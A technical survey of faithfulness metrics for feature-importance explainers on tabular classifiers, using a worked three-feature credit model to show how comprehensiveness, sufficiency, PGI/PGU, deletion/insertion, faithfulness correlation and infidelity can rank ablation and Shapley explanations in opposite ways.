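# Faithfulness and diversity metrics for feature-importance explainers on tabular classifiers

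## What feature-importance explainers produce and why they need judging

A tabular classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts the rows of a table into classes. Each row might describe a loan applicant and each column, or *feature*, a fact such as income or age; the classes might be "will repay" and "will default". Many accurate classifiers, including neural networks, combine the features in ways that nobody can follow by reading the model, so people use feature-importance explainers. An explainer takes a model and one row and gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the prediction for that row. The best-known explainers, LIME and SHAP, date from 2016 and 2017. Different explainers often give conflicting numbers for the same prediction, and faithfulness and diversity metrics are meant to help data scientists choose between them.

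### Scores, attributions and baselines

A classifier usually computes a number for a class, most often a probability, before it predicts that class. This number is the model score, written $s(x)$ for a row $x$. An explainer outputs an *attribution vector*, which contains one signed number per feature, positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered it. Readers usually look only at the top-$k$ features, the $k$ features with attributions largest in absolute value. Because this ranking ignores sign, the first feature listed may be a strong reason against the prediction.

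To work out what a feature contributed, an explainer needs a version of the row without that feature. Few models accept a blank cell, so explainers fill the gap with a reference value, and the full set of reference values is called the *baseline*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, lists all zeros, the average row and rows drawn from the training data among the common choices. Column medians are another. Every attribution is relative to the baseline, so a modest income may count in an applicant's favour when the baseline is zero and against the same applicant when it is the median.

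A small invented credit model makes these ideas concrete. It has three on/off features: $x_1$ is 1 if the applicant offers collateral, $x_2$ is 1 if there is a guarantor, and $x_3$ is 1 if the applicant has a steady job. The baseline is all zeros, an applicant with none of the three. The score is the probability of repayment:

$$s(x) = 0.1 + 0.6\cdot\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.2\cdot x_3$$

The maximum means that either collateral or a guarantor secures the loan, and having both adds nothing. Only eight rows are possible, so a small table can list the model's output for each one.

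| Security offered $(x_1, x_2)$ | No steady job ($x_3=0$) | Steady job ($x_3=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| None (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Collateral only (1, 0) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Guarantor only (0, 1) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Both (1, 1) | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The applicant (1, 1, 1) scores 0.9, which is 0.8 above the baseline. How much of that did each feature contribute?

### How four explainers work

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods all work by removing features from the model's input and observing the effect. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they track, and how they summarise the results as one number per feature. Feature ablation, LIME and Kernel SHAP all belong to this family. On the credit model, these three can use the same eight scores, but they summarise them differently.

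**Feature ablation** sets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the rest alone, and records how far the score falls. (Covert and colleagues list this as "occlusion" and keep "feature ablation" for retraining the model without a column, which is a different and much costlier exercise.) For the applicant (1, 1, 1):

- without collateral, $s(0,1,1) = 0.9$, a fall of 0;
- without the guarantor, $s(1,0,1) = 0.9$, a fall of 0;
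- without the steady job, $s(1,1,0) = 0.7$, a fall of 0.2.

The attribution vector is (0, 0, 0.2).

**Kernel SHAP** estimates Shapley values, which come from a rule in cooperative game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Calculating them involves starting at the baseline, switching on the applicant's features one at a time, and crediting each feature with the rise it causes in the score. The credit depends on the order, so it is averaged over every order. Three features have six orders. In the three where collateral comes before the guarantor, collateral raises the score by 0.6 and the guarantor adds nothing. In the other three, the guarantor raises it by 0.6 and collateral adds nothing. Each therefore averages (3 × 0.6 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 0.3. The steady job adds 0.2 in every order. The Shapley attributions are (0.3, 0.3, 0.2), which sum to 0.8, the gap between the applicant's score of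 0.9 and the baseline score of 0.1.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the work that introduced SHAP, give the same average as a sum over subsets. With $F$ the set of all features and $s(S)$ the score when only the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[s(S \cup \{i\}) - s(S)\bigr]$$

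For collateral, the empty subset has weight 1/3 and a rise of 0.6, and the subset holding only the steady job has weight 1/6 and a rise of 0.6. The two subsets that contain the guarantor contribute nothing. That gives 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 again.

The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, and a table with twenty columns already has more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's contribution was to show that a weighted linear regression recovers the same values, so that an explainer can estimate them from a sample of subsets. For $M$ features, a row that keeps $m$ of them receives the weight

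$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{m}\,m\,(M-m)}$$

The full row and the baseline have infinite weight, so the fitted formula must match both exactly. On the credit model, the other six rows each have weight 1/3, and the best fit has coefficients (0.3, 0.3, 0.2). This fit is still poor, missing four of those six rows by 0.3, because no sum of separate contributions can reproduce a maximum.

**LIME** also fits a linear model, with different weights. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it to approximate a model near a single row. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for tabular data. LIME creates many altered copies of the row, in which each feature either keeps its value or takes a replacement. It scores every copy with the model, weights each copy by its closeness to the original row, and fits a simple linear model,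 the *local surrogate*, to the scores. The surrogate's coefficients are the attributions. Each copy's weight is $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original row and $\sigma$ is a width the user chooses.

Changing that width alone can move LIME's coefficients for this model anywhere between the ablation vector and the Shapley vector. Suppose LIME uses all eight credit rows, can report any number of features, and halves a row's weight for each replaced feature. The surrogate's coefficients are then (0.2, 0.2, 0.2). They approach the ablation vector (0, 0, 0.2) as the width shrinks and the Shapley vector (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) as it grows.

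**Integrated gradients** takes another route. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it for models with a gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes slightly. The gradient at the row itself can mislead. Take a one-feature score that rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature is responsible for the whole rise from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the row, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

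$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-feature case, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the correct value. The attributions always sum to $s(x) - s(x')$, a property the paper calls *completeness*. The method does not suit decision trees, which have no useful gradient. It is also awkward for the credit model because, even if the model's switches could take values between 0 and 1, the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) runs along the kink where $x_1 = x_2$ and the maximum has no gradient. Splitting the gradient evenly between $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives the Shapley vector, but software that breaks the tie differently gives different attributions.

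### Why both credit vectors are reasonable

Both (0, 0, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) are arithmetically correct. A lender who wants to know whether the guarantor's missing paperwork matters should look at the ablation vector, which gives the guarantor zero because the collateral still secures the loan. But the same vector is an odd account of where the 0.9 came from, because it gives zero to two features that together supply three quarters of the rise above the baseline. If both went missing, the score would drop to 0.3.

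The Shapley vector accounts for the whole rise and gives two interchangeable features the same value, but its 0.3 for collateral does not match the effect of any single change to the application. Taking collateral away from this applicant changes the score by 0, giving it to an applicant with nothing changes it by 0.6, and 0.3 is an average of such cases. The two vectors also rank the features differently, with the steady job first under ablation and last under Shapley.

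Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values with a uniqueness theorem. Among explainers that express the score as a base value plus one contribution per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three properties: the base value and contributions sum to the score, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to the score as before, whatever other features are present. The theorem settles the choice for someone who wants all three properties, but a lender asking about lost paperwork is not asking for numbers that sum to the score.

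Sundararajan and colleagues concede a similar point about their own method, integrated gradients. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline and the row (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the entire change to $x_1$, the smaller value, while Shapley values split it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

### Conflicting explanations of real predictions

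Anyone can read the credit model's formula and see where the disagreement comes from, but this isn't possible with a trained neural network. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Pima Indians dataset, a standard table of medical records. A neural network classified one patient, aged 37 with a glucose reading of 154 and a body mass index (BMI) of 31.3, as diabetic. Four explainers gave four accounts of that prediction. Three of them appeared above, and the fourth is the plain gradient at the patient's own row. The pedigree function in the table is a score for family history of diabetes.

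| Explainer | Main features pushing towards "diabetic" | Main features pushing against |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Pedigree function, the most important | None singled out |
| SHAP | Glucose, the most important | BMI |
| LIME | Glucose, BMI | Insulin |
| Integrated gradients | Glucose, BMI | Blood pressure |

A doctor may want to know whether this patient's weight counted towards the diagnosis. LIME and integrated gradients give BMI a positive number, but SHAP gives it a negative one, and the doctor can't tell from the four vectors which to believe.

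Explainers often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists considered explainers to disagree when they picked different top features, ranked the top features in a different order, or gave features opposite signs. Differences in the raw numbers did not worry them, because 24 of the 25 thought the numbers were not comparable between explainers.

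Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement directly, using six explainers on two tables. COMPAS has seven features on 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit has twenty on 1,000 loan applicants. For a neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the features in partly reversed order for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, and it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Some pairs agreed closely. For example, integrated gradients tended to match an explainer that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. But the two use similar calculations, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

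In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues found 14 people who met such conflicts in their daily work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite algorithm or the one with better documentation. Five described no way of deciding, and two proposed a metric of some kind. The sample is tiny, so these proportions should not carry much weight. Researchers have not done much better. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of about 300 papers that proposed new explainers, a third of which supported their methods with anecdotes alone. It also points out that loose standards make it easier to hide how a model works. For example, a company whose model relies on race or sex can look for an explanation that leaves this out.

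### Faithfulness and what people confuse with it

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. The term needs a clear definition because usage varies between papers. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected mathematical definitions of the qualities of explanations and found that researchers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. For example, what one paper calls robustness, another may call stability or even fidelity.

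Plausibility to people is the quality most easily mistaken for faithfulness. When participants in Krishna and colleagues' survey chose between two conflicting explanations, 32% of the reasons they gave were that one matched intuition better. Judging explanations by intuition fails where an explanation would be most useful. Ribeiro and colleagues recall a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. A faithful explanation of a model that had learned this correlation would correctly rank the ID number near the top, even though the ranking would look absurd.

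Lundberg and Lee's experiment shows how the two can be confused. They told 52 people a story in which three men earned money according to the best score any of them achieved, the same maximum rule as in the credit model. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, the group earned five dollars, and the participants divided the credit. Shapley values give the men 3, 2 and 0 dollars, whereas ablation would give 1, 0 and 0. In this and a companion task, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the rival explainers in the study, which did not include ablation. This is decent evidence about how people like to share credit when they already know the rule, but not about whether an explainer has recovered a rule that nobody knows.

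*Stability* means that an explanation changes little when the row changes little, or when someone runs the explainer again. Knab and colleagues report that LIME's attributions can vary between repeated runs on the same row. But a stable explanation can still be wrong. An explainer that returned (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) for every credit applicant would be perfectly stable, but wrong about the applicant (0, 0, 1), who has neither collateral nor a guarantor. And if a model's score jumps between neighbouring rows, its explanations may need to jump too.

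*Simplicity* conflicts with faithfulness more directly. Nobody can absorb hundreds of attributions, so Ribeiro and colleagues let the user cap the number of features that LIME reports. If the model used more features than the cap allows, the shorter list is easier to read but omits some of them.

Researchers have judged explainers in several ways. Some perturb the features that an explanation ranks highly and check whether the model's score changes. Others compare the attribution vector with a known answer, for instance on a model whose coefficients can be read directly. Some test predictiveness, or whether the top-$k$ features are enough to recover the model's output on real rows. Others assess how diverse the samples are that an explainer learns from or returns.

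## Testing an explanation by changing features and watching the output

If a classifier relies on a feature, changing that feature should change its score. The most widely used faithfulness metrics build on this idea. An evaluator takes the features that an explainer ranked highly, replaces or perturbs their values, runs the model again and measures how far the score moves. If it hardly moves, the explainer seems to have picked the wrong features.

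The case for testing explanations by changing features and watching the output is strong because the test doesn't require a known correct explanation, which nobody has for most models. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) points out that a proper check would need each feature's "true" influence, and that researchers commonly substitute the drop in predicted probability after removing a feature. The evaluator only has to run the model, so the same test works for neural networks, decision trees and commercial models that reveal only their output.

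The test also doesn't depend on what people expect the model to use. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) make this argument for image classifiers in *RISE*. A model may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. An explanation that highlights the road is then correct, but comparing it with a human outline of the car would mark it wrong. Likewise, if a medical model relies on the patient's ID number, changing that number will change the model's output.

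Changing an input is an experiment on the model. Past loan data alone can't show which features a model responds to, because income is correlated with education, age and many other features. If an evaluator changes only the income in one row and the score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the change in income caused the drop.

Researchers have turned this idea into several formulas. On the credit model, these formulas often give opposite results for two explanations of the applicant (1, 1, 1). With the features ordered as collateral, guarantor and steady job, the two explanations are the ablation vector (0, 0, 0.2) and the Shapley vector (0.3, 0.3, 0.2).

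### Removing the top features or keeping only them

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed two metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, for explanations that pick out the words that mattered to a text classifier. Researchers have since applied them to tables, with columns in place of words. *CID* (2025) uses them on two medical tables, Diabetes and Heart, and *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) applies closely related measures to the columns of relational databases.

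Write $T_k$ for the top-$k$ features of an explanation, $x_{\setminus T}$ for the row with the features in $T$ set to the baseline, and $x_T$ for the row that keeps only the features in $T$ and sets all the others to the baseline. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}_k = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus T_k}) \qquad\quad \text{sufficiency}_k = s(x) - s(x_{T_k})$$

Higher comprehensiveness is better, because the score should fall when the important features go. Lower sufficiency is better, because the important features should be able to hold the score up by themselves. (The name is confusing, since a *low* sufficiency means that the features suffice.)

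The applicant's own score is 0.9. The remaining scores come straight from the table of eight rows in the previous section.

| Explanation | $k$ | Top features | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 1 | Job | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Shapley | 1 | Collateral | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Ablation | 2 | Job, collateral | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
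| Shapley | 2 | Collateral, guarantor | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Collateral and the guarantor are tied in both vectors. Collateral comes first in the table, but reversing their order would give the same numbers.

With one feature, the ablation vector does better on comprehensiveness (0.2 against 0) and the Shapley vector does better on sufficiency (0.2 against 0.6). With two features, both results reverse. The Shapley vector's pair is collateral and the guarantor, and removing both lowers the score, so this vector has the higher comprehensiveness. The ablation vector's pair is one form of security and the job, which are enough for a score of 0.9, so its sufficiency is perfect.

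These values mean little without a baseline. Picking one feature at random would average 0.07 on comprehensiveness and 0.33 on sufficiency, so at $k = 1$ each vector does worse than chance on one of the two metrics. DeYoung and colleagues report random rankings alongside their results for the same reason. For a classifier of movie reviews, LIME scored 0.19 on comprehensiveness, against 0.06 for random rankings of the words, and 0.09 on sufficiency, against 0.33. This is good evidence that LIME had found words the model used, though it comes from text rather than tabular data.

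High comprehensiveness shows that the score on this row depends on the selected features taken together, relative to this baseline. It doesn't show that each of them matters, that their order is right or that the features left out have no effect. Low comprehensiveness doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant, since collateral scores 0 here only because the guarantor keeps the score up when collateral is removed. Low sufficiency shows that the selected features can produce the score from the baseline, but other sets may do so equally well. For example, the guarantor and the job also reach 0.9 without collateral. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* notes that such metrics "evaluate predictive utility rather than exact content".

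Comprehensiveness can also penalize a correct explanation when a feature counts against the prediction. Suppose a recent missed payment has lowered an applicant's score from 0.9 to 0.6, and a correct explanation gives it −0.3, the largest attribution in absolute value. Removing it raises the score, so comprehensiveness at $k = 1$ is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. DeYoung and colleagues call a negative value counter-intuitive if the selected features really were the reason for the prediction, but here the explanation is correct. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, avoid the problem by ranking features by signed attribution, so that only features said to support the prediction come first. An evaluator who ranks by absolute value should also use the absolute change in the score.

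Both metrics require a choice of $k$. DeYoung and colleagues set it to the average number of words that people had marked as evidence, or alternatively averaged the metric over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Tabular datasets rarely have such markings, so evaluators usually fix a percentage of the columns or average over many values of $k$. When the metrics are averaged over every $k$ from 0 to 3 on the credit model, the ablation vector scores 0.30 on comprehensiveness and 0.35 on sufficiency, and the Shapley vector scores 0.35 and 0.30. The Shapley vector is therefore better on both metrics, although it was worse on one at $k = 1$ and on the other at $k = 2$.

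### Adding noise to important and unimportant features

Removal is a drastic change. Two metrics from OpenXAI, a toolkit for comparing explainers on tabular classifiers, use small disturbances instead. The *prediction gap on important features* (PGI) is the average change in the score when random noise disturbs the top-$k$ features and the others stay fixed. The *prediction gap on unimportant features* (PGU) is the same average with noise on all the other features:

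$$\text{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q(T_k)}\,\bigl|s(x) - s(x')\bigr| \qquad\quad \text{PGU}_k = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q(\overline{T}_k)}\,\bigl|s(x) - s(x')\bigr|$$

Here $q(T)$ produces copies of the row with noise on the features in $T$, and $\overline{T}_k$ contains every feature outside the top $k$. Higher PGI and lower PGU are better. For numerical columns the noise is Gaussian, and the toolkit reports the area under each metric's curve as $k$ varies. The settings are the noise size and the range of $k$.

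Gaussian noise makes no sense for the credit model's on/off features, so suppose that the test switches each selected feature off with probability one half. At $k = 1$ the steps are:

- **PGI, ablation vector:** the job goes half the time and costs 0.2, so the average change is 0.1.
- **PGI, Shapley vector:** losing collateral costs nothing while the guarantor remains, so the average change is 0.
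- **PGU, ablation vector:** collateral and the guarantor both go a quarter of the time, which costs 0.6, so the average change is 0.15.
- **PGU, Shapley vector:** the guarantor and the job are now the disturbed features. Losing the guarantor costs nothing because collateral stays, and losing the job costs 0.2 half the time, so the average change is 0.1.

The ablation vector does better on PGI and the Shapley vector on PGU, as with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. But this result depends on how the features are disturbed. If the formula accepted fractional values and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 replaced the switching, disturbing collateral would change the score by 0.024 on average and disturbing the job by only 0.016, so the Shapley vector would do better on PGI. This happens because noise pushes collateral above the guarantor half the time, which raises the maximum,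 whereas removal can only push it below.

A high PGI is therefore evidence that the score is sensitive to the top features near this row's values. It is weak evidence of what would happen without those features. The difference matters for decision trees, whose scores change only when a value crosses a threshold. If the noise is too small to move income across a threshold, income adds nothing to PGI, even if it decided which branch the applicant went down. Both metrics use absolute changes, so they handle the missed payment correctly but can't detect a wrong sign. An explanation that listed the missed payment as counting in the applicant's favour would get the same PGI.

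A low PGU shows that the model's output barely changes when the features that the explanation ranked low are perturbed. It doesn't show that the features ranked high affect the output, because a model whose output never changed would have a PGU of zero for every explanation. The two metrics are therefore more informative together.

### Following the score as features go one by one

Another way to avoid fixing $k$ is to remove the features one at a time, highest attribution first, until none are left, and plot the score at each step. The method began with images under the name "pixel-flipping". Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, credit it to Bach and colleagues and to Samek and colleagues, and call the property it measures *selectivity*. A steep early drop gives a small area under the curve, so a smaller area is better.

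Petsiuk and colleagues call this the *deletion* metric and pair it with *insertion*, which starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order. The score should climb quickly, so a larger area is better. With $d$ features and the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1, the areas are

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{s(x_{\setminus T_{k-1}}) + s(x_{\setminus T_k})}{2} \qquad\quad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{s(x_{T_{k-1}}) + s(x_{T_k})}{2}$$

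For the ablation vector, the deletion scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1. Each pair of consecutive scores averages 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 in turn, and the area under the curve is the mean of these averages, 0.63. The same calculation gives the other areas. The last row of the table adds a feature order that neither vector gives.

| Order of features | Deletion scores | Area (lower is better) | Insertion scores | Area (higher is better) |
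|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation: job, collateral, guarantor | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Shapley: collateral, guarantor, job | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Collateral, job, guarantor | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 |

The Shapley order beats the ablation order on both metrics. The third order is the best possible on insertion but the worst possible on deletion. The score rises fastest when an explanation lists one form of security and then the job, but falls fastest when it lists both forms of security together, so no order is best on both metrics.

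*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a study of image classifiers, argues for deletion over insertion when the two conflict, because deletion starts at the real input and its first steps stay close to it, while insertion starts at an arbitrary baseline far away. The argument also applies to tables, since the first rows in a deletion test differ from a real applicant in only one or two columns. But insertion is the relevant test when an applicant wants to know which few facts would be enough for approval.

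Both areas depend only on the order in which the explanation ranks the features, not on the sizes of the attributions, so (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) and (9, 8, 0.001) get identical results. A good area is evidence that the explanation ranks features with a large joint effect early.

Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) adapted these curves to tabular classifiers in *BASED-XAI* and called the method an *ablation study*. They rank the features separately for each row, replace the top-ranked feature in every row, measure the model's performance on the whole test set, and then continue with the next feature. Because the curve summarizes many predictions, it can hide rows on which the explainer failed. Measuring performance also requires the true labels, which the metrics above don't use.

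Models usually receive a table's categorical column as a set of on/off inputs, one per category, so German Credit's 20 columns become 54 inputs. Removing these inputs one at a time can produce an applicant with no job category. Hameed and colleagues therefore add up the attributions of a column's inputs, rank the column as a whole and replace it with a valid category, such as the most common one. For numerical columns, they compare three replacements: the column's median, a random value from the training data, and a value as far away as possible. They also keep the test's replacement values separate from the explainer's baseline, because if the two always match, nobody can tell which caused a result.

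They add three checks to every curve:

- A model trained on shuffled labels shows how low performance can go when there is nothing to learn. If the curve falls below that level, the altered rows have probably become too unlike real data to test anything.
- Four extra columns of random numbers show where the ranking stops being informative. Changes in the curve beyond the best-ranked random column deserve little attention.
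- A random removal order shows how quickly performance falls without any explanation.

Hameed and colleagues also expect a good explanation to produce the largest drops first. This expectation is too strict where features interact. On the credit model, the Shapley order gives drops of 0, 0.6 and 0.2, and no order gives drops that shrink at every step. *CID* also warns that interactions and correlations between features can make such curves irregular. An irregular curve alone is not evidence against an explanation.

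### Comparing the attributions with the changes in score

The metrics so far use an explanation only to pick or order features. Three others also use the attribution values, comparing them with how much the score falls when features are removed. The next table contains all the values needed to compute these three metrics for the credit model. Its last two columns sum each vector's attributions for the removed features.

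| Features removed | Fall in score | Ablation sum | Shapley sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Job | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Collateral, guarantor | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Collateral, job | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Guarantor, job | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

**Faithfulness Estimate** comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who used it on standard tables to compare LIME, SHAP and a neural network of their own design. It removes one feature at a time and correlates the falls with the attributions $\phi_i$:

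$$\text{FE} = \operatorname{corr}_{i}\bigl(\phi_i,\; s(x) - s(x_{\setminus \{i\}})\bigr)$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. Its main setting is the baseline. On the credit model, the falls in output are (0, 0, 0.2). The ablation vector is identical to these falls, so it scores +1. The Shapley vector's lowest value is for the only feature with a fall, and its three values plotted against the falls lie on a descending straight line, so it scores −1.

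A score of −1 on this metric shows that the attributions run opposite to the effects of removing features one at a time. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) selects the metric as well suited to tabular classification, but takes −1 to mean that the features an explanation treated as important were actually unimportant. This reading is too strong. In the credit model, the Shapley vector scores −1, yet the two features it ranks highest supply 0.6 of the 0.8 rise above the baseline.

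An explanation can score +1 even when its values have the wrong size or sign, because correlation doesn't change with scale or shift. For example, (5, 5, 5.1) and (−0.5, −0.5, −0.4) also score +1. If all the features matter equally, the correct explanation gives them all the same value, so the correlation is undefined.

**Faithfulness correlation** extends the comparison to groups of features. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, fix a group size $n$, remove groups of that size, and correlate each fall with the sum of the group's attributions:

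$$\text{FC}_n = \operatorname{corr}_{|S| = n}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; s(x) - s(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr)$$

Higher is again better, with a maximum of 1. For $n = 1$, the results match the Faithfulness Estimate, +1 for ablation and −1 for Shapley. For $n = 2$, these results are reversed. The falls are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The ablation sums, (0, 0.2, 0.2), are lowest where the fall is largest, giving a correlation of −1. The Shapley sums, (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), are highest where the fall is largest, giving a correlation of +1. The correlations are this extreme because each comparison in this tiny example has only two distinct points. A real table would usually give values in between.

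With $n = 1$ and a shared baseline, an explainer that uses feature ablation scores +1 whenever the falls in output vary, because the metric compares its attributions with the same numbers calculated again. A perfect score therefore does not show whether ablation was the right method. Larger groups avoid this problem, but there are many of them. A table with 20 columns has 4,845 groups of four, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that sampling only some of them may give an inaccurate estimate. A high score on a good sample supports the conclusion that groups with larger total attributions have larger effects, but only for groups of that size.

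**Infidelity** measures the size of the errors directly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced correlation with a squared error, partly because it is easier to optimise, and allowed any kind of perturbation $I$:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. The term $\phi^{\top} I$ multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and adds up the results, which gives the fall in output that the explanation predicts. In the credit model, each removed feature changes by 1, so the predicted falls are the sums in the table. Other models may require rescaling the attributions first. Suppose an applicant's income is 10 thousand above the baseline and has a Shapley value of 0.2. Multiplying the two predicts a fall of 2, which is impossible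 for a probability, so the evaluator must first divide the Shapley value by 10 to get an effect per thousand.

The distribution of perturbations is the crucial setting:

- **One feature at a time:** the ablation vector makes no errors and scores 0. The Shapley vector is wrong by 0.3 twice, so it scores (0.09 + 0.09 + 0) / 3 = 0.06.
- **Two at a time:** the ablation vector is wrong by 0.6 once and scores 0.36 / 3 = 0.12. The Shapley vector is wrong by 0.3 twice and scores 0.06.
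- **All three at once:** the ablation vector predicts 0.2 instead of 0.8 and scores 0.36. The Shapley vector scores 0.

Yeh and colleagues prove that this pattern is general, so the choice of perturbations in effect determines which explainer scores best. Removing single features makes the ablation explanation optimal, perturbing single features by a vanishingly small amount makes the gradient optimal, and removing groups of features with the Kernel SHAP weights makes Shapley values optimal.

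Some perturbations favour no familiar explainer. If all six partial removals in the table count equally, both credit vectors score 0.06, and the vector (0.18, 0.18, 0.08) does better, with 0.024. This vector fails under the Kernel SHAP weights, which also give infinite weight to removing every feature, because its attributions sum to only 0.44 instead of 0.8. Using the full removal alone is a much weaker test because it checks only completeness. Sarpong and Commey list completeness as a separate evaluation metric and note that methods designed to satisfy it pass trivially. The vector (0, 0, 0.8), which gives all the credit to the job, would also pass.

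A low infidelity is the most informative of the three results because it shows that the attributions predict how much the output changes. It justifies trusting those predictions only for the kind of change tested. For example, the ablation vector is exact when one document is missing but off by 0.6 when two are missing.

### Toolkits and their default settings

Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024), in *BEExAI*, compare the main software for running these tests. BEExAI is their own toolkit, made for tables.

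| Toolkit | Metrics in total | Metrics of faithfulness | Which perturbation metrics it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenXAI | 22 | 8 | PGI, PGU |
| Quantus | 37 | 12 | Faithfulness Estimate, among others |
| BEExAI | 9 | 6 | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation, infidelity, a deletion curve |

OpenXAI's remaining faithfulness metrics compare explanations with a known answer. Quantus is the largest collection, but Sithakoul and colleagues note that some of its metrics overlap or are versions of one another, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent metrics. Infidelity is also available in Captum, a general library of explainers for neural networks. BEExAI's deletion curve is called AUC-TP. Its sixth faithfulness metric, monotonicity, checks whether more important features bring larger improvements as the evaluator adds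 them one by one.

The software has defaults for most of the choices described above. According to BEExAI's *Metrics* documentation, comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the top 30% of features, and faithfulness correlation uses groups of 20% of the features and 20 repetitions. On German Credit, this tests 20 of the 4,845 possible groups. On a table with five columns, each group is a single feature, and in that setting no explainer can score higher than ablation. For infidelity, BEExAI adds Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is the average distance between pairs of rows, so its result may differ from an infidelity calculated by removing features.

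The baseline is another such choice. Sithakoul and colleagues use zero in their benchmark, arguing that it tends to bring a neural network's output close to zero, while Hameed and colleagues think the median is more meaningful for tables. Either can create off-manifold rows, and a change in the score may then reflect the model's unreliability on those rows rather than the feature's importance. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline, the number of features and the kind of noise, and two toolkits can give the same explanation different scores even if neither contains an error.

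### Why redundancy reverses the results

On the credit model, all the reversals occur because collateral and the guarantor are redundant. Removing either one leaves the score unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 0.6, so no single importance value for collateral can match the results of both tests.

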